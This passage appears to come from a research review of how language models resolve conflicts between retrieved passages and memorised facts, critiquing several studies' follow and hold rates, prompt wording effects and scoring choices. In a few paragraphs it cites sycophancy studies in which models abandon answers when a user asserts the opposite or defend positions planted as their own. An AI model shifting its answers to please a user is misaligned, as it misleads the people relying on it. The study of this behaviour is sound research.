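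If 47% is a follow rate, 96 − 47 compares two values of the same measure, and the published 49-point gap is correct by accident. But the statement that the 2021 models held on 47% of items is wrong, because they held on 17% in that result.

### Many passages at once

Search systems usually return several passages, so *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* repeated the name-swap test on Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based system that can read 100 passages together, with the answer swapped in every passage. On Natural Questions, the system gave the original answer on 2.4% of items and the substituted one on 64.5%, a ratio of 0.036. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the ratio was 0.085.

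A hundred retrieved passages might override a model's memory when a single passage cannot. The researchers tested this by varying the number of passages separately in training and at test time.

| Passages per question in training | Passages per question at test | Ratio, Natural Questions | Ratio, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.141 | 0.348 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.133 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.036 | 0.085 |

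The fall in reliance on memory came mostly from training. A system trained with 100 passages per question relied little on memory even when it read only one at test time. The correct answer appeared in the 100 passages for 89% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 49% for a single passage, so the system could learn that the text usually contained the answer. This agrees with Longpre and colleagues' finding about the quality of training passages. The comparison is not exact, because each row uses only the questions that its system answered correctly.

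### Passages on both sides

The same researchers also swapped the name in only half of the passages that contained the answer. The system then preferred the original answer by 52% to 25% on Natural Questions and by 59% to 15% on TriviaQA. The researchers concluded that it used memory to break ties. However, the unaltered passages were more coherent, so a reader with no memory of the subject might have preferred them too. The preference weakened when the researchers used more realistic alternative answers.

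Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by having language models write the passages for both sides. When the models read one passage from each side, the memorisation ratio on PopQA ranged from 0.43 for ChatGPT to 0.65 for GPT-4. They call this a strong "confirmation bias" because the ratios were far higher than when the models read only contrary text.

That comparison exaggerates the bias. A reader with no prior opinion would split evenly between two equally good passages, so the right baseline is 0.5. Against that baseline, six of the eight models favoured memory, most of them slightly, while ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B leaned against it. When there were two passages on each side, all eight favoured memory, with ratios from 0.54 to 0.76, although some of the added passages were real Wikipedia text.

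Shortening the evidence gave a better demonstration. When the researchers cut the passage contradicting ChatGPT's memory down to a bare statement of its answer, the share of cases in which ChatGPT followed it fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. When they cut the passage supporting its memory in the same way, the share in which it kept its original answer barely changed, from 42.7% to 43.9%. ChatGPT needed supporting detail to adopt an unfamiliar answer but not to keep the one it already had.

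The order of the passages could matter more than whether they supported the model's memory. Llama 2 7B's ratio was 0.33 when the passage matching its memory came first and 0.83 when it came second. GPT-4's ratio changed by less than 2 points.

### Real documents

When Kortukov and colleagues gave models real passages that corrected their mistakes, the models rarely kept their original answers. Across six question sets, the three main models did so on between 0.1% and 6.2% of items. Longpre and colleagues had found much higher rates on two of those sets in 2021. The rate on NewsQA was up to 75% in their study but below 1% in Kortukov's, and the rate on Natural Questions was up to 20% in theirs but below 2% in Kortukov's.

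The prompt probably explains part of this difference. The researchers tried 30 instructions on each question set and kept the one that produced the most correct answers from the passage. For four of the six sets, the chosen instruction told the model to answer "by extracting information directly from the context". This selection favours instructions that make models follow the passage.

Scoring also affected the results. The researchers judged answers with a model trained to recognise equivalent wording, such as "three" and "3", and removed items on which the remembered answer did not really contradict the passage. When they repeated the test on Llama 2 7B with exact matching and no such filter, its hold rates rose from 0.4–3.4% to 2.1–9.2%, and its follow rate on Natural Questions fell from about 80% to 39%. Many of the extra "held" answers were actually correct.

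Even the better scoring left many doubtful cases in the "neither" group. When the researchers read 100 such replies from Mixtral, the strongest of the three models, they found that 42 were in the wrong format and 23 were correct answers that the scoring had rejected.

In the remaining cases where the model kept its remembered answer, that answer was more likely to appear in the passage, a pattern that name swaps cannot reveal. For example, one passage said that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. The model kept its remembered answer, "Beyoncé". Depending on the question set, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 32% to 88% of the items where Llama 2 7B kept its answer, compared with 5% to 28% of all conflict items.

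To test whether the mention itself caused the error, the researchers added the remembered answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, Llama 2 7B's hold rate rose from 1.4% to 12.5%. Models in this study held most often when the text mentioned the remembered answer, and a name swap deletes every such mention.

### What differed between the studies

| Study | Models | Trained for the task? | Contrary text | Passages at test | Scoring |
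|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | T5 | Yes, mostly with one retrieved passage | Swapped names | 1 | Exact match |
| *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* | Mainly Fusion-in-Decoder | Yes, with up to 100 passages | Swapped names | 1 to 100 | Exact match |
| Xie and colleagues | Eight general-purpose models | No | Swapped names and fluent text | 1 to 4 | Multiple choice |
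| Kortukov and colleagues | Mainly Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral | No | Real documents | 1 | Equivalent wording accepted |

All four studies used question answering, so differences in task type cannot explain why they disagreed. Sun and colleagues' account of the history is therefore wrong about the dispute that started this field, though it could still hold for later studies that used other tasks.

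Even if the instruction counts as part of the task, it does not explain the reversal that Xie and colleagues found between swapped and fluent passages, because the instruction stayed the same. Models also followed coherent text in both studies, although the instructions differed. Kortukov and colleagues usually told models to extract the answer from the passage, while Xie and colleagues, in their one-sided tests, told models to use the given information "and your knowledge".

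The experiments support two more specific explanations for the gap between the 2021 and 2023 results. Training on reliable passages made the T5 systems stick to memory less often, and fluent text made the general-purpose models follow retrieved text more often. How much each contributed is unknown, because the model generation, training, passages and scoring all changed together.

### A 2026 rerun on 31 models

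In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues published a test of 31 models, from GPT-2 (released in 2019) to Qwen3-32B, under uniform conditions. They repeated a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The test used 47,299 prompts about capitals and smaller sets on five other subjects, such as who wrote a book and which sport an athlete plays.

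Larger models generally held more often. The rank correlation between size and hold rate was 0.53 overall, where 1 would mean every larger model held more than every smaller one. Part of this effect comes from knowledge rather than preference, because small models often had no answer to hold. The correlation was about 0.8 for authors, company founders and athletes' sports. It was weaker for capitals (0.48) and official languages (0.43), which even fairly small models knew well.

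A small model with a high follow rate may be copying names from the prompt rather than accepting the statement. The researchers changed the sentence to "The capital of Poland is not London" and compared the probabilities each model gave the two cities. The smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, still favoured the city in the prompt on 97% of items, about as often as before, so the word "not" seems to have had little or no effect. The same change lowered the 12-billion-parameter model's rate from 51% to 9%.

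The finding about fluent text held up well. Replacing the false sentence with a coherent passage of roughly 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) raised the follow rate in all 31 models, by 1 to 57 points, with a median of 19. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 39% to 97%, while one GPT-2 model was already at 94% and had little room to rise. This extends the result of Xie and colleagues to many newer models, although the coherent passages were again also longer and contained more evidence.

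#### Opposite effects of post-training

Developers usually turn a basic text predictor into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found that it had no consistent effect on whether they preferred retrieved text or memory.

| Post-trained models | Change in hold rate, capitals | Change in hold rate, all subjects |
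|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −10.0 points | −12.7 points |
| Ministral-3 Instruct | +41.4 points | +20.9 points |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning | −13.8 points | −5.0 points |

The two Ministral-3 versions came from the same base models but moved in opposite directions. Individual results varied even more. On book authors, post-training lowered the hold rate of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 60 points and raised that of the same-size Ministral-3 Instruct model by 62.

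These figures may not reflect how the models behave in normal use. Assistants normally receive prompts in a chat format, but the researchers gave every model plain text to keep the inputs identical. They also limited replies to ten tokens, which left the reasoning models no room to reason.

#### The effect of wording

The largest effect came from rewording the question, which changed Qwen3-14B's hold rate by up to 95 points. The researchers tried five wordings. The model held on 0% of items in the question-and-answer form, 71% when the prompt continued "The capital of Poland is", and 95% when "Of course" came before those words. Qwen3-32B's hold rate went from 2% to 95%. "Of course" may make the text read like the start of a correction, but the researchers did not establish why the wording changed the results.

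Wording can also reverse a comparison between models, so a ranking found with one prompt may not apply to another. Under the question-and-answer form, GPT-2 XL held on about 31% of items, far more than Qwen3-14B. But wording changed the hold rates of GPT-2 models by at most 16 points, so under "Of course" GPT-2 XL held on at most 48% of items, about half of Qwen3-14B's rate with that prompt.

A hold rate from a single prompt therefore depends on both the model and the wording. The 95-point swing is nearly twice the 49-point gap that Jeripity Venkata set out to explain, and the early studies all worded their prompts differently. Comparisons that keep the wording fixed, such as the one between swapped and fluent passages, are still informative, but only for that wording until someone repeats them with others. The wording test covered only short false statements about capitals, so the swings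 could be smaller for fluent passages or other subjects.

Experimenters can guard against this by testing several wordings and reporting the range of results.

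## The three-regime account and its experiment

In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata proposed that earlier studies disagreed because they had mixed up three situations, which he calls regimes, in which a model has a false passage in its prompt. The prompt may contain only the passage and the question, the model may already have given its own answer, or the user may have told it which source to use. He argues that a different factor governs which source the model favors in each regime.

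| Regime | What the model sees | Main factor |
|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | A passage and a question | Quality of the passage |
| Competing answers | Its own earlier answer, or a passage supporting that answer, and a passage against it | Memory strength |
| Named source | A passage, a question and a task that settles which source should win | Type of task |

The false sentence that names Ridley Scott as the director of *The Dark Knight* illustrates the three regimes. On this account, a model that sees only the sentence and the question should accept or reject the sentence according to the quality of the text, and the film's fame should hardly matter. If the model has already answered "Christopher Nolan", fame should matter a great deal, because models are less likely to change their answers about well-known facts. If a user asks for an answer "based on this document", the model should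 give Scott's name, however famous the film.

The account also assumes that any passage, even an irrelevant one, makes a model less likely to answer from memory. Results from Xie and colleagues support this. When they gave ChatGPT one irrelevant passage and several answers to choose from, it picked its remembered answer 9.8% of the time and "Uncertain" 72.0% of the time. Llama 2 7B picked an answer taken from the irrelevant text 92.4% of the time. Jeripity Venkata's experiment has no irrelevant passages, so it cannot measure how much of the drop in answers from memory comes from simply having text in the prompt.

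### The four contradictions

Jeripity Venkata lists four contradictions in earlier research and explains each by sorting the studies into regimes.

| Apparent contradiction | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|
| Models kept their answers against swapped names but gave them up for fluent passages | Both tests used a passage alone, and the fluent text was more coherent |
| Models follow a lone contrary passage but favour memory when passages disagree | Disagreeing passages create competing answers |
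| Memory mattered with one passage but hardly at all with 100 | A mass of passages overwhelms memory, so the model behaves as it would with a passage alone |
| The same conflict has opposite correct answers on different tasks | The task decides which source should win |

The explanation for swapped names and fluent passages is well supported, because Xie and colleagues compared the two on the same models. But it is incomplete, because the T5 systems in the 2021 study had also learned from unreliable passages.

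The contrast between lone and disagreeing passages is real, but both results come from the same paper. Xie and colleagues reported them as the effects of two different conditions. Jeripity Venkata presents them as a contradiction between two studies. He cites Xie and colleagues for the disagreeing-passage result and credits the lone-passage result to "Augenstein et al. (2024)", but the identifier in that bibliography entry belongs to the Xie paper.

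His explanation for the number of passages conflicts with his explanation for swapped names. To explain the swapped names, he places the single-passage test by Longpre and colleagues in the passage-alone regime, but his claim that extra passages can outweigh memory requires the same test to involve competing answers. The evidence in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* also counts against him, because systems trained on 100 passages seldom answered from memory even when they read only one.

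The last item concerns what models should do, not what they did. Two tasks can have different correct answers without any study contradicting another.

### How the experiment worked

Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA and divided them into three equal groups by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views. The least popular group ranged from 27 to 373 views, the middle group from 379 to 2,864, and the most popular from 2,893 to 492,490. For each question, he wrote a single sentence stating a wrong answer of the same kind as the correct one. A question about the obscure film *Supercock*, directed by Gus Trikonis, came with the sentence "The director of Supercock is David Nutter."

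He tested three commercial models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and two open ones (DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) under four conditions, which took 8,970 calls. He used another 1,000 calls to compare two instructions on 100 questions, for a total of 9,970.

| Condition | Prompt |
|---|---|
| No-context probe | The question |
| Passage alone | The false sentence, then the question |
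| Prior answer in one message | "You said", the model's unaided answer and "Now:", then the false sentence and the question |
| Prior answer in two turns | The question, with the model's unaided answer as its own reply; then a new message with "New source disagrees.", the false sentence and the question again |
| Document only | An order to answer "Based ONLY on the following document" and to ignore prior knowledge |
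| Own knowledge | An order to answer "based on your own knowledge", with a warning that the document "may contain errors" |

A program searched each reply for the false answer and the remembered one, and counted it as following, holding or neither.

The design has an important gap because Jeripity Venkata ran the no-context probe but did not use it to select questions. All 450 stayed in for every model, although the models answered only 40% to 62% correctly without context. Some wrong replies may have reflected firm but mistaken beliefs, but others may have been guesses or admissions of ignorance, where the model had no memory for the false sentence to contradict.

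### Follow rates with and without a prior answer

The table gives the share of all replies that followed the false sentence. The last two columns divide the two-turn results by popularity.

| Model | Correct unaided | Passage alone | Prior answer, one message | Prior answer, two turns | Two turns, least popular | Two turns, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
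| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

All five models followed the false sentence less often in the two-turn condition than with the passage alone. The rate fell by 12 to 14 percentage points for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Llama, 43 for DeepSeek and less than 2 for Gemini. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the regime matters more than the model. But in the two-turn condition the models differed by up to 43 points, about three times the effect of the regime on Claude, GPT-5.5 or Llama.

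A quarter of DeepSeek's two-turn replies gave neither answer, and only about 21% kept the remembered one, so its large fall also did not come mainly from sticking to the remembered answer.

#### What the popularity coefficients mean

Jeripity Venkata used a regression to estimate how the odds of following the false sentence change with a subject's popularity, measured in page views. The odds are the number of replies that follow the sentence for each one that holds. The coefficients ranged from −0.38 for GPT-5.5 to −0.50 for Gemini. A negative coefficient means that models follow the false sentence less often on more popular subjects.

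Each coefficient gives the effect of raising the logarithm of page views by one. The results for the three popularity groups fit natural logarithms, on which a tenfold rise in page views is a step of about 2.303. For Claude, whose coefficient was −0.391, the calculation is:

change in odds for ten times the page views = *e*^(−0.391 × 2.303) ≈ 0.41

If Claude follows the false sentence on 95% of questions at one level of popularity, its odds of following it are 19 to 1. The odds fall to about 7.7 to 1 (a follow rate of 89%) with ten times the page views, and to about 3.1 to 1 (76%) with a hundred times. Across the five models, each tenfold increase in page views multiplies the odds by between 0.31 and 0.42.

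Gemini has the steepest coefficient but almost no visible gradient, because it followed the false sentence in all but about 18 of its 444 two-turn replies. The regression dropped any of the rest that matched neither answer. When Jeripity Venkata counted "neither" as a separate outcome, Gemini's effect was no longer statistically significant, and he describes it as suggestive.

He also misreports one of these figures when he discusses safety. He writes that GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 94.6% of the time even on well-known facts, and infers that a false claim about the director of *Interstellar* would "almost certainly" override the model's knowledge. But 94.6% is the rate for the least popular subjects. The rate for the most popular ones was 71.0%.

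#### Whether the gradient reflects memory strength

Models are less likely to know obscure facts, so the gradient could partly reflect missing memories instead of weak ones. Jeripity Venkata checked this only for the one-message prompt, not for the two-turn prompt, where GPT-5.5's gradient appears and Claude's is much larger. With the one-message prompt, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had answered wrongly unaided and 56.6% of those it had answered correctly. The other four models showed no significant difference.

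Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, provide cleaner evidence that certainty matters once a model has answered. They measured certainty directly, instead of inferring it from page views, by asking models to judge 240 short moral scenarios and sampling 21 answers to each. They then replayed one of the model's answers, added a line in which the user stated the opposite opinion, and asked again. A matched control omitted only that line. Across ten commercial models, the user's opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often on scenarios where the model's samples were divided than on those where all 21 agreed.

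A moral judgement does not depend on storing a particular fact, so missing memories are unlikely to explain this result. But the result concerns a user's opinion rather than a passage about the world.

### What an earlier answer changes

Jeripity Venkata thinks that once a model has stated its answer, its memory competes with the passage. He found that GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when a single message reminded it of its answer, but 84.0% of the time when the answer was in its own earlier turn. He suggests that commercial models treat "You said" as information from the user rather than as their own commitment.

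The wording also changed between these two conditions, although he writes that only the structure of the conversation did. Unlike the one-message prompt, the two-turn prompt includes the sentence "New source disagrees" and asks the question twice. Announcing the disagreement might make a model more suspicious of the new claim, while repeating the question might suggest that its first answer was wrong. Llama's follow rate rose by 2.5 points between the same two prompts. The experiment also lacks a control like Huang and Zhang's, in which the model answers again without seeing the false sentence.

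#### Hiding the earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, isolated the effect of an earlier answer more carefully. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice attributed to another language model, with that adviser's supposed accuracy. The model could see its earlier answer in half the tests, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

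When the advice contradicted the model's earlier answer, the model changed its answer 39.2% of the time if the earlier one was visible to it and 85.0% if it was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible to them.

In another test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right. It moved away from the visible answer 8.8% of the time when that answer was its own, but 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced it with the wrong one, so it was not just copying the visible answer.

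#### Memory or consistency with the text

These results confirm that a model is less likely to change its answer once it has given one, but they do not show that the earlier answer has this effect by activating memory. Once "Christopher Nolan" is in the conversation, the name is also part of the prompt, so a model could repeat it to stay consistent with what it has already written, without using its memory of the film again.

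Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed an answer the model had not chosen, either "Yes" or "No", in the model's own turn after a question such as "Is chess a sport?", and then asked a different question about the same subject, such as "Is chess physically demanding?" In 22 open models, the answer to the second question shifted with the planted word. The two versions of each conversation differed only in that word, and the model's memory was the same in both, so the planted word must have caused the shift.

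*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) planted positions that models had not preferred when asked unaided. Models adopted such a position more often when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgement than as another AI's, by 31 to 74 points in older models and 5 to 27 in newer ones. They then defended the position against a counter-argument. The effect depended on the word "your", which suggests that small wording changes could strengthen or weaken a one-message reminder.

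Huang and Zhang found that both the text and the model's own leaning matter. They placed a model's less common answer in its earlier turn and asked again without pushback. The model returned to its usual answer only about half as often as it would have when answering afresh, so the planted text had an effect. But when a user argued for the usual answer, nine of ten models gave up the planted one far more readily. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, the earlier answer was always the model's own, so both influences pushed in the same direction and the experiment could not separate them.

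#### Why Gemini hardly changes

Gemini followed the false sentence at least 96% of the time in all three conditions without a source instruction. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to a tendency to defer to supplied text, because Gemini followed the false sentence far less often when told to use its own knowledge.

A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) used only questions that all five of their models answered correctly on repeated tries, and paired each with a passage supporting a wrong answer. GPT and Claude kept their own answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open models. Gemini mentioned the conflict much more often in its reasoning than in its reply to the user, and it sometimes adopted the passage's answer even after pointing out the conflict.

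Even so, a single form of challenge is a poor basis for ranking models. Huang and Zhang's study compared how models ranked by how much they changed their answers when a user stated a contrary opinion and when a user merely questioned the answer. The average correlation between the two rankings was about zero. GPT-5 mini changed its answers 38 percentage points more often than in the control after a contrary opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. "New source disagrees", followed by a rival answer, is only one possible challenge, and Gemini might resist another.

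### Instructions that name a source

The 100-question comparison of instructions produced the most striking result. According to the published table, every model followed the false sentence 100% of the time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Gemini 11.8%, Llama 50.6% and DeepSeek 70.8%.

These percentages leave out replies that matched neither answer. The paper's separate results by popularity imply that Gemini followed the false sentence on 6 of the 100 questions. Six is 11.8% of 51, so the other 49 replies must have matched neither answer. The same calculation gives whole numbers for every model:

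| Model, told to use its own knowledge | Followed | Held | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

These counts show an even larger fall in following than the published table does. They give weaker support to the claim that models returned to their memory. Jeripity Venkata writes that Claude gave its trained answer 92.4% of the time, but it did so on only 61 of the 100 questions. As he argues, Gemini can avoid the false answer when told to, but it gave its remembered answer less than half the time.

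Popularity still made a difference under the own-knowledge instruction, though the evidence comes mainly from the two open models. Llama followed the false sentence on 19 of 34 questions in the least popular group and 9 of 33 in the most popular, while DeepSeek followed it on 26 and 13. Claude's reported decline from 11.8% to zero is a change from four replies to none.

Jeripity Venkata calls task framing "the single most powerful variable" in his study, but for DeepSeek the two-turn condition had a larger effect. It lowered the follow rate by 43 points compared with the passage alone, while the published difference between the two instructions is 29 points. He also includes passage quality among the weaker influences, although he never varied it.

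The larger problem is that Jeripity Venkata borrows the task categories of Sun and colleagues but varies the instruction rather than the task. Both prompts ask the same factual question, such as who directed *Supercock*, and differ in the source they tell the model to use, so he tests only whether models follow that instruction. To show an effect of task type, he would have had to compare different tasks, such as summarising the document and answering a factual question, without telling the model which source to trust.

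The own-knowledge prompt also warns that the document may contain errors, while the document-only prompt does not. Some models might have rejected the false answer because of the warning alone. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the instruction to use memory.

### Influences that combine

If the regimes are as distinct as Jeripity Venkata proposes, popularity should have little effect when a model sees a passage alone. Four of his models followed the passage 94% to 100% of the time in every popularity group, which seems to confirm this, but rates this close to 100% would hide an effect if there were one.

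The multiplier of 0.41 shows why. Multiplying the odds by 0.41 lowers a follow rate of 99.5% to 98.8%, a change that a study of 150 questions per group could easily miss, but it lowers a rate of 80% to 62%.

Llama's follow rates were low enough for an effect to show, and with the passage alone they fell from 94.7% on the least popular subjects to 72.0% on the most popular. That 23-point drop is about three quarters of the 31-point drop in the two-turn condition, so most of the drop occurred without any prior commitment.

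Jeripity Venkata examined 60 cases in which Llama did not follow the lone sentence. A minority involved absurd claims, such as that *Breaking Bad* was directed by John Farrow, who died decades before it began. In most of the others, Llama had the right answer in memory, and he suggests that this memory was strong enough to compete without a prior commitment. This explanation is reasonable, but it removes the boundary between the regimes, because it implies that memory strength matters in the passage-alone regime too.

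Other experiments found similar results. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models a single false statement and found that just over half of the models held to their remembered answers more firmly for well-known countries. In the latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's initial confidence predicted whether it would change its answer, even when its earlier answer was hidden. When Gemma was told that the adviser was right 60% of the time, it changed its answer in more than half of cases unless its initial confidence was above 92%.

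All the false statements in Jeripity Venkata's experiment were short assertions of the same kind, so, as he acknowledges, the claim that passage quality governs the passage-alone regime rests on other people's work. Luo and colleagues add some support for the claim, since their models accepted openly implausible claims least often. The models accepted wrong answers most often on psychology questions, where they also flagged the conflict least often.

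But repetition matters as well as the quality of a passage. Fouilhé and colleagues raised the follow rate in the Pythia models, a family of older open models, to between 85% and 97% just by stating the false sentence twice, which made the text no more coherent.

The results fit a simpler account, in which passage quality, memory strength, an earlier answer and an instruction all influence the same choice. A strong enough influence makes the others hard to detect. Every model follows the document almost all the time when told to use only that, so popularity appears irrelevant. But when told to use their own knowledge, Llama and DeepSeek are far from either always or never following the document, and popularity matters again.

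Jeripity Venkata's advice still holds on this simpler account. Anyone comparing two studies should check whether the model had already answered and whether the prompt named a source, because either can change the follow rate by tens of percentage points.

### Memory strength and uniqueness

Jeripity Venkata divides the certainty of a memory into two parts, strength and uniqueness. Strength is how often the fact appeared in the training text, which he estimates from page views. Uniqueness is how consistently the text stated it. For example, the text is likely to give one birthplace for a long-dead author but several head coaches for a football club, because the coach changes every few years. He estimates uniqueness from the number of edits in Wikidata, treating fewer edits as a sign of greater uniqueness.

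The idea comes from *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a model is harder to correct with a passage when a fact has several versions. The researchers compared 2,500 questions about facts never edited in Wikidata with 2,495 about facts that editors had changed. They also collected 694 questions on disputed points from controversial Wikipedia articles. For the unedited and edited facts, they gave three models of about 7 billion parameters either a genuine Wikipedia extract or a copy in which a similar name replaced the answer.

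Facts with several versions were harder to change than unedited ones, even though the models had already been exposed to more than one answer. Llama 2 switched to the passage's answer on 78.4% of items about unedited facts but only 61.0% of items about edited ones. The rates were 70.5% and 51.6% for Mistral, and 61.5% and 44.8% for Qwen2.

Llama 2 switched to the passage's answer 17 points less often on items about edited facts than on items about unedited ones. Most of that drop was made up by replies that gave neither the passage's answer nor the model's unaided one. The model kept its unaided answer on 9.4% of items about edited facts, only 3 points more than the 6.2% for unedited facts.

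This finding is a problem for the three-regime account. If uniqueness adds to certainty, and certainty makes models resist contradicting text, then facts with a single version should be the hardest to override, but in Marjanović and colleagues' results they were the easiest. The test also gave models only a passage, with no prior answer, although Jeripity Venkata cites the test as evidence about competing answers.

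#### Why the two studies disagree

In his own data, Jeripity Venkata found that page views predicted resistance but edits did not. The pooled coefficients were −0.918 for page views and +0.020 for edits, the latter indistinguishable from zero. The page-view coefficient looks about twice as large as those for the individual models, but it is consistent with the same effect measured in base-10 logarithms, since −0.40 × 2.303 ≈ −0.92. Page views and edits had a correlation of only −0.002.

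He attributes the disagreement to subject matter, because his questions mostly concern stable facts about films and books, while *DYNAMICQA* includes facts that change. But Marjanović and colleagues also took their unedited and edited questions from PopQA, so the subjects overlap heavily.

A more likely cause is that the two studies counted different things. Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the particular fact, with a maximum of 23. Jeripity Venkata counted all edits to the subject's entry, which averaged between 68 and 77 in his three popularity groups. Adding an award to Rand Paul's entry, for example, raises the count for the entry but not the count for his father's name. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that this may have hidden an effect. The studies also differ in their models and in whether the model had already given an answer.

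He also misreports the correlation between popularity and persuasion in *DYNAMICQA* as −0.10. The published figure is positive, so passages changed the models' answers slightly more on popular subjects. He then contrasts a coefficient of −0.08 for edits with −0.05 for popularity, but the −0.05 appears to refer to the popularity of the answer, whereas he measures the popularity of the question's subject.

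*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, repeats the conclusion that a fact's history of change predicts resistance better than its popularity does. The original evidence is modest. The correlation between edits and persuasion was −0.27, and all the predictors together explained about 14% of the variation. Without a passage, the three models answered only 7% to 13% of the unedited and edited questions correctly, so they had no correct memory to override on most of them.

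## Prompts that rank the two sources or require both

The two instructions that Jeripity Venkata compared each rule out one source, but many real requests are less absolute. A company may want its assistant to answer from the staff handbook and use general knowledge only where the handbook doesn't cover the question. A user may trust the model on familiar subjects and want it to consult a document only when unsure. Some prompts ask the model to check a passage before using it, and some questions need one fact from the passage and another from memory.

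### Passage only, passage first and memory first

Wu and colleagues tested three instructions on four open models, two from Llama 3.1 and two from Qwen2.5. Under the passage-only instruction, the model must use relevant text even if it is incorrect, and reply "I don't know" if nothing in the text is relevant. The passage-first instruction is the same, but the model may use its own knowledge when the text is irrelevant. Under the memory-first instruction, the model must use its own knowledge if it is certain, and the text otherwise.

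The researchers combined each instruction with text that matched the model's memory, contradicted it or had nothing to do with the question. Applied to the director of *The Dark Knight*, the design gives nine correct answers:

| Instruction | Matching passage | Conflicting passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage only | Christopher Nolan | Ridley Scott | "I don't know" |
| Passage first | Christopher Nolan | Ridley Scott | Christopher Nolan |
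| Memory first | Christopher Nolan | Christopher Nolan | Christopher Nolan |

The strictest score counts a question as correct only if the model gives the right answer in all nine cells. A model that always follows relevant text scores zero, because it writes "Ridley Scott" even when the instruction puts memory first. To score well, a model must change its behaviour with the instruction.

A drawback of the strict score is that small error rates compound. If a model is right 90% of the time in each of the nine cells and its errors are independent, its strict score is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. It would need about 93% in every cell to reach 50%. If all its errors fell on the same questions, however, the 90% model would score 90%.

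No model reached 50% on any of the three question sets, and Llama 3.1 8B came close to zero. The larger model in each family outscored the smaller one, by up to 38 points for Qwen2.5 and 36 for Llama 3.1. The scoring was strict, so these results do not mean that the models disobeyed most instructions.

Some of the errors also had little to do with choosing a source. The researchers built the 231 questions in one set, URAQ, from simple facts, such as that a hummingbird can hover, and altered versions of those facts. They removed any fact that at least one of the models did not know. But each question takes four steps of reasoning, so a model can choose the right source and still reason incorrectly. The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, scored up to 44 points lower on URAQ than on the other sets.

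#### Opposite responses to one restriction

Instructing the models to use only the passage affected the Llama and Qwen families differently. The researchers tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several encyclopedia articles, with passages that contradicted the accepted answer. Compared with the other two instructions, the passage-only instruction lowered the Llama models' accuracy by up to 10.2 points and raised the Qwen models' by almost 20. A question counted toward these figures only if the model also answered it correctly with a passage that matched the accepted answer.

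The result is odd because the passage-only and passage-first prompts require the same answer when the text is relevant. They differ only in whether the model may use its memory when the text is irrelevant, which was not the case here.

Wu and colleagues suggest that Llama depends more on supplied text, while Qwen makes better use of memory when allowed to. That explanation fits poorly, since a model that depends on supplied text should easily follow an instruction to use only that text. Sorting the errors on conflicting passages into refusals and answers from memory would have helped identify the cause, but they did not do this.

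On matching passages, the passage-only instruction lowered scores for both families, by up to 12.1 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers sampled and sorted the errors on questions that a model missed under this instruction but answered correctly under the others. In 52% to 98% of these errors, depending on the model and question set, the model answered "I don't know" even though one of the passages contained the answer.

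With the passage-only prompt, adding more irrelevant text lowered the Llama models' score by up to 60.1 points but hardly changed the Qwen models' score.

Under the two instructions that allow memory, models sometimes answered better when given more irrelevant text. One model was asked whether plants make food by "photosynthesis or moonthesis". It replied "No" when given one irrelevant passage, but correctly explained photosynthesis when given 1,000. The longer reply broke the prompt's rule that answers be only a number, a name, or yes or no. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models dropping that format and reasoning in full sentences.

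### Asking for a check and naming a winner

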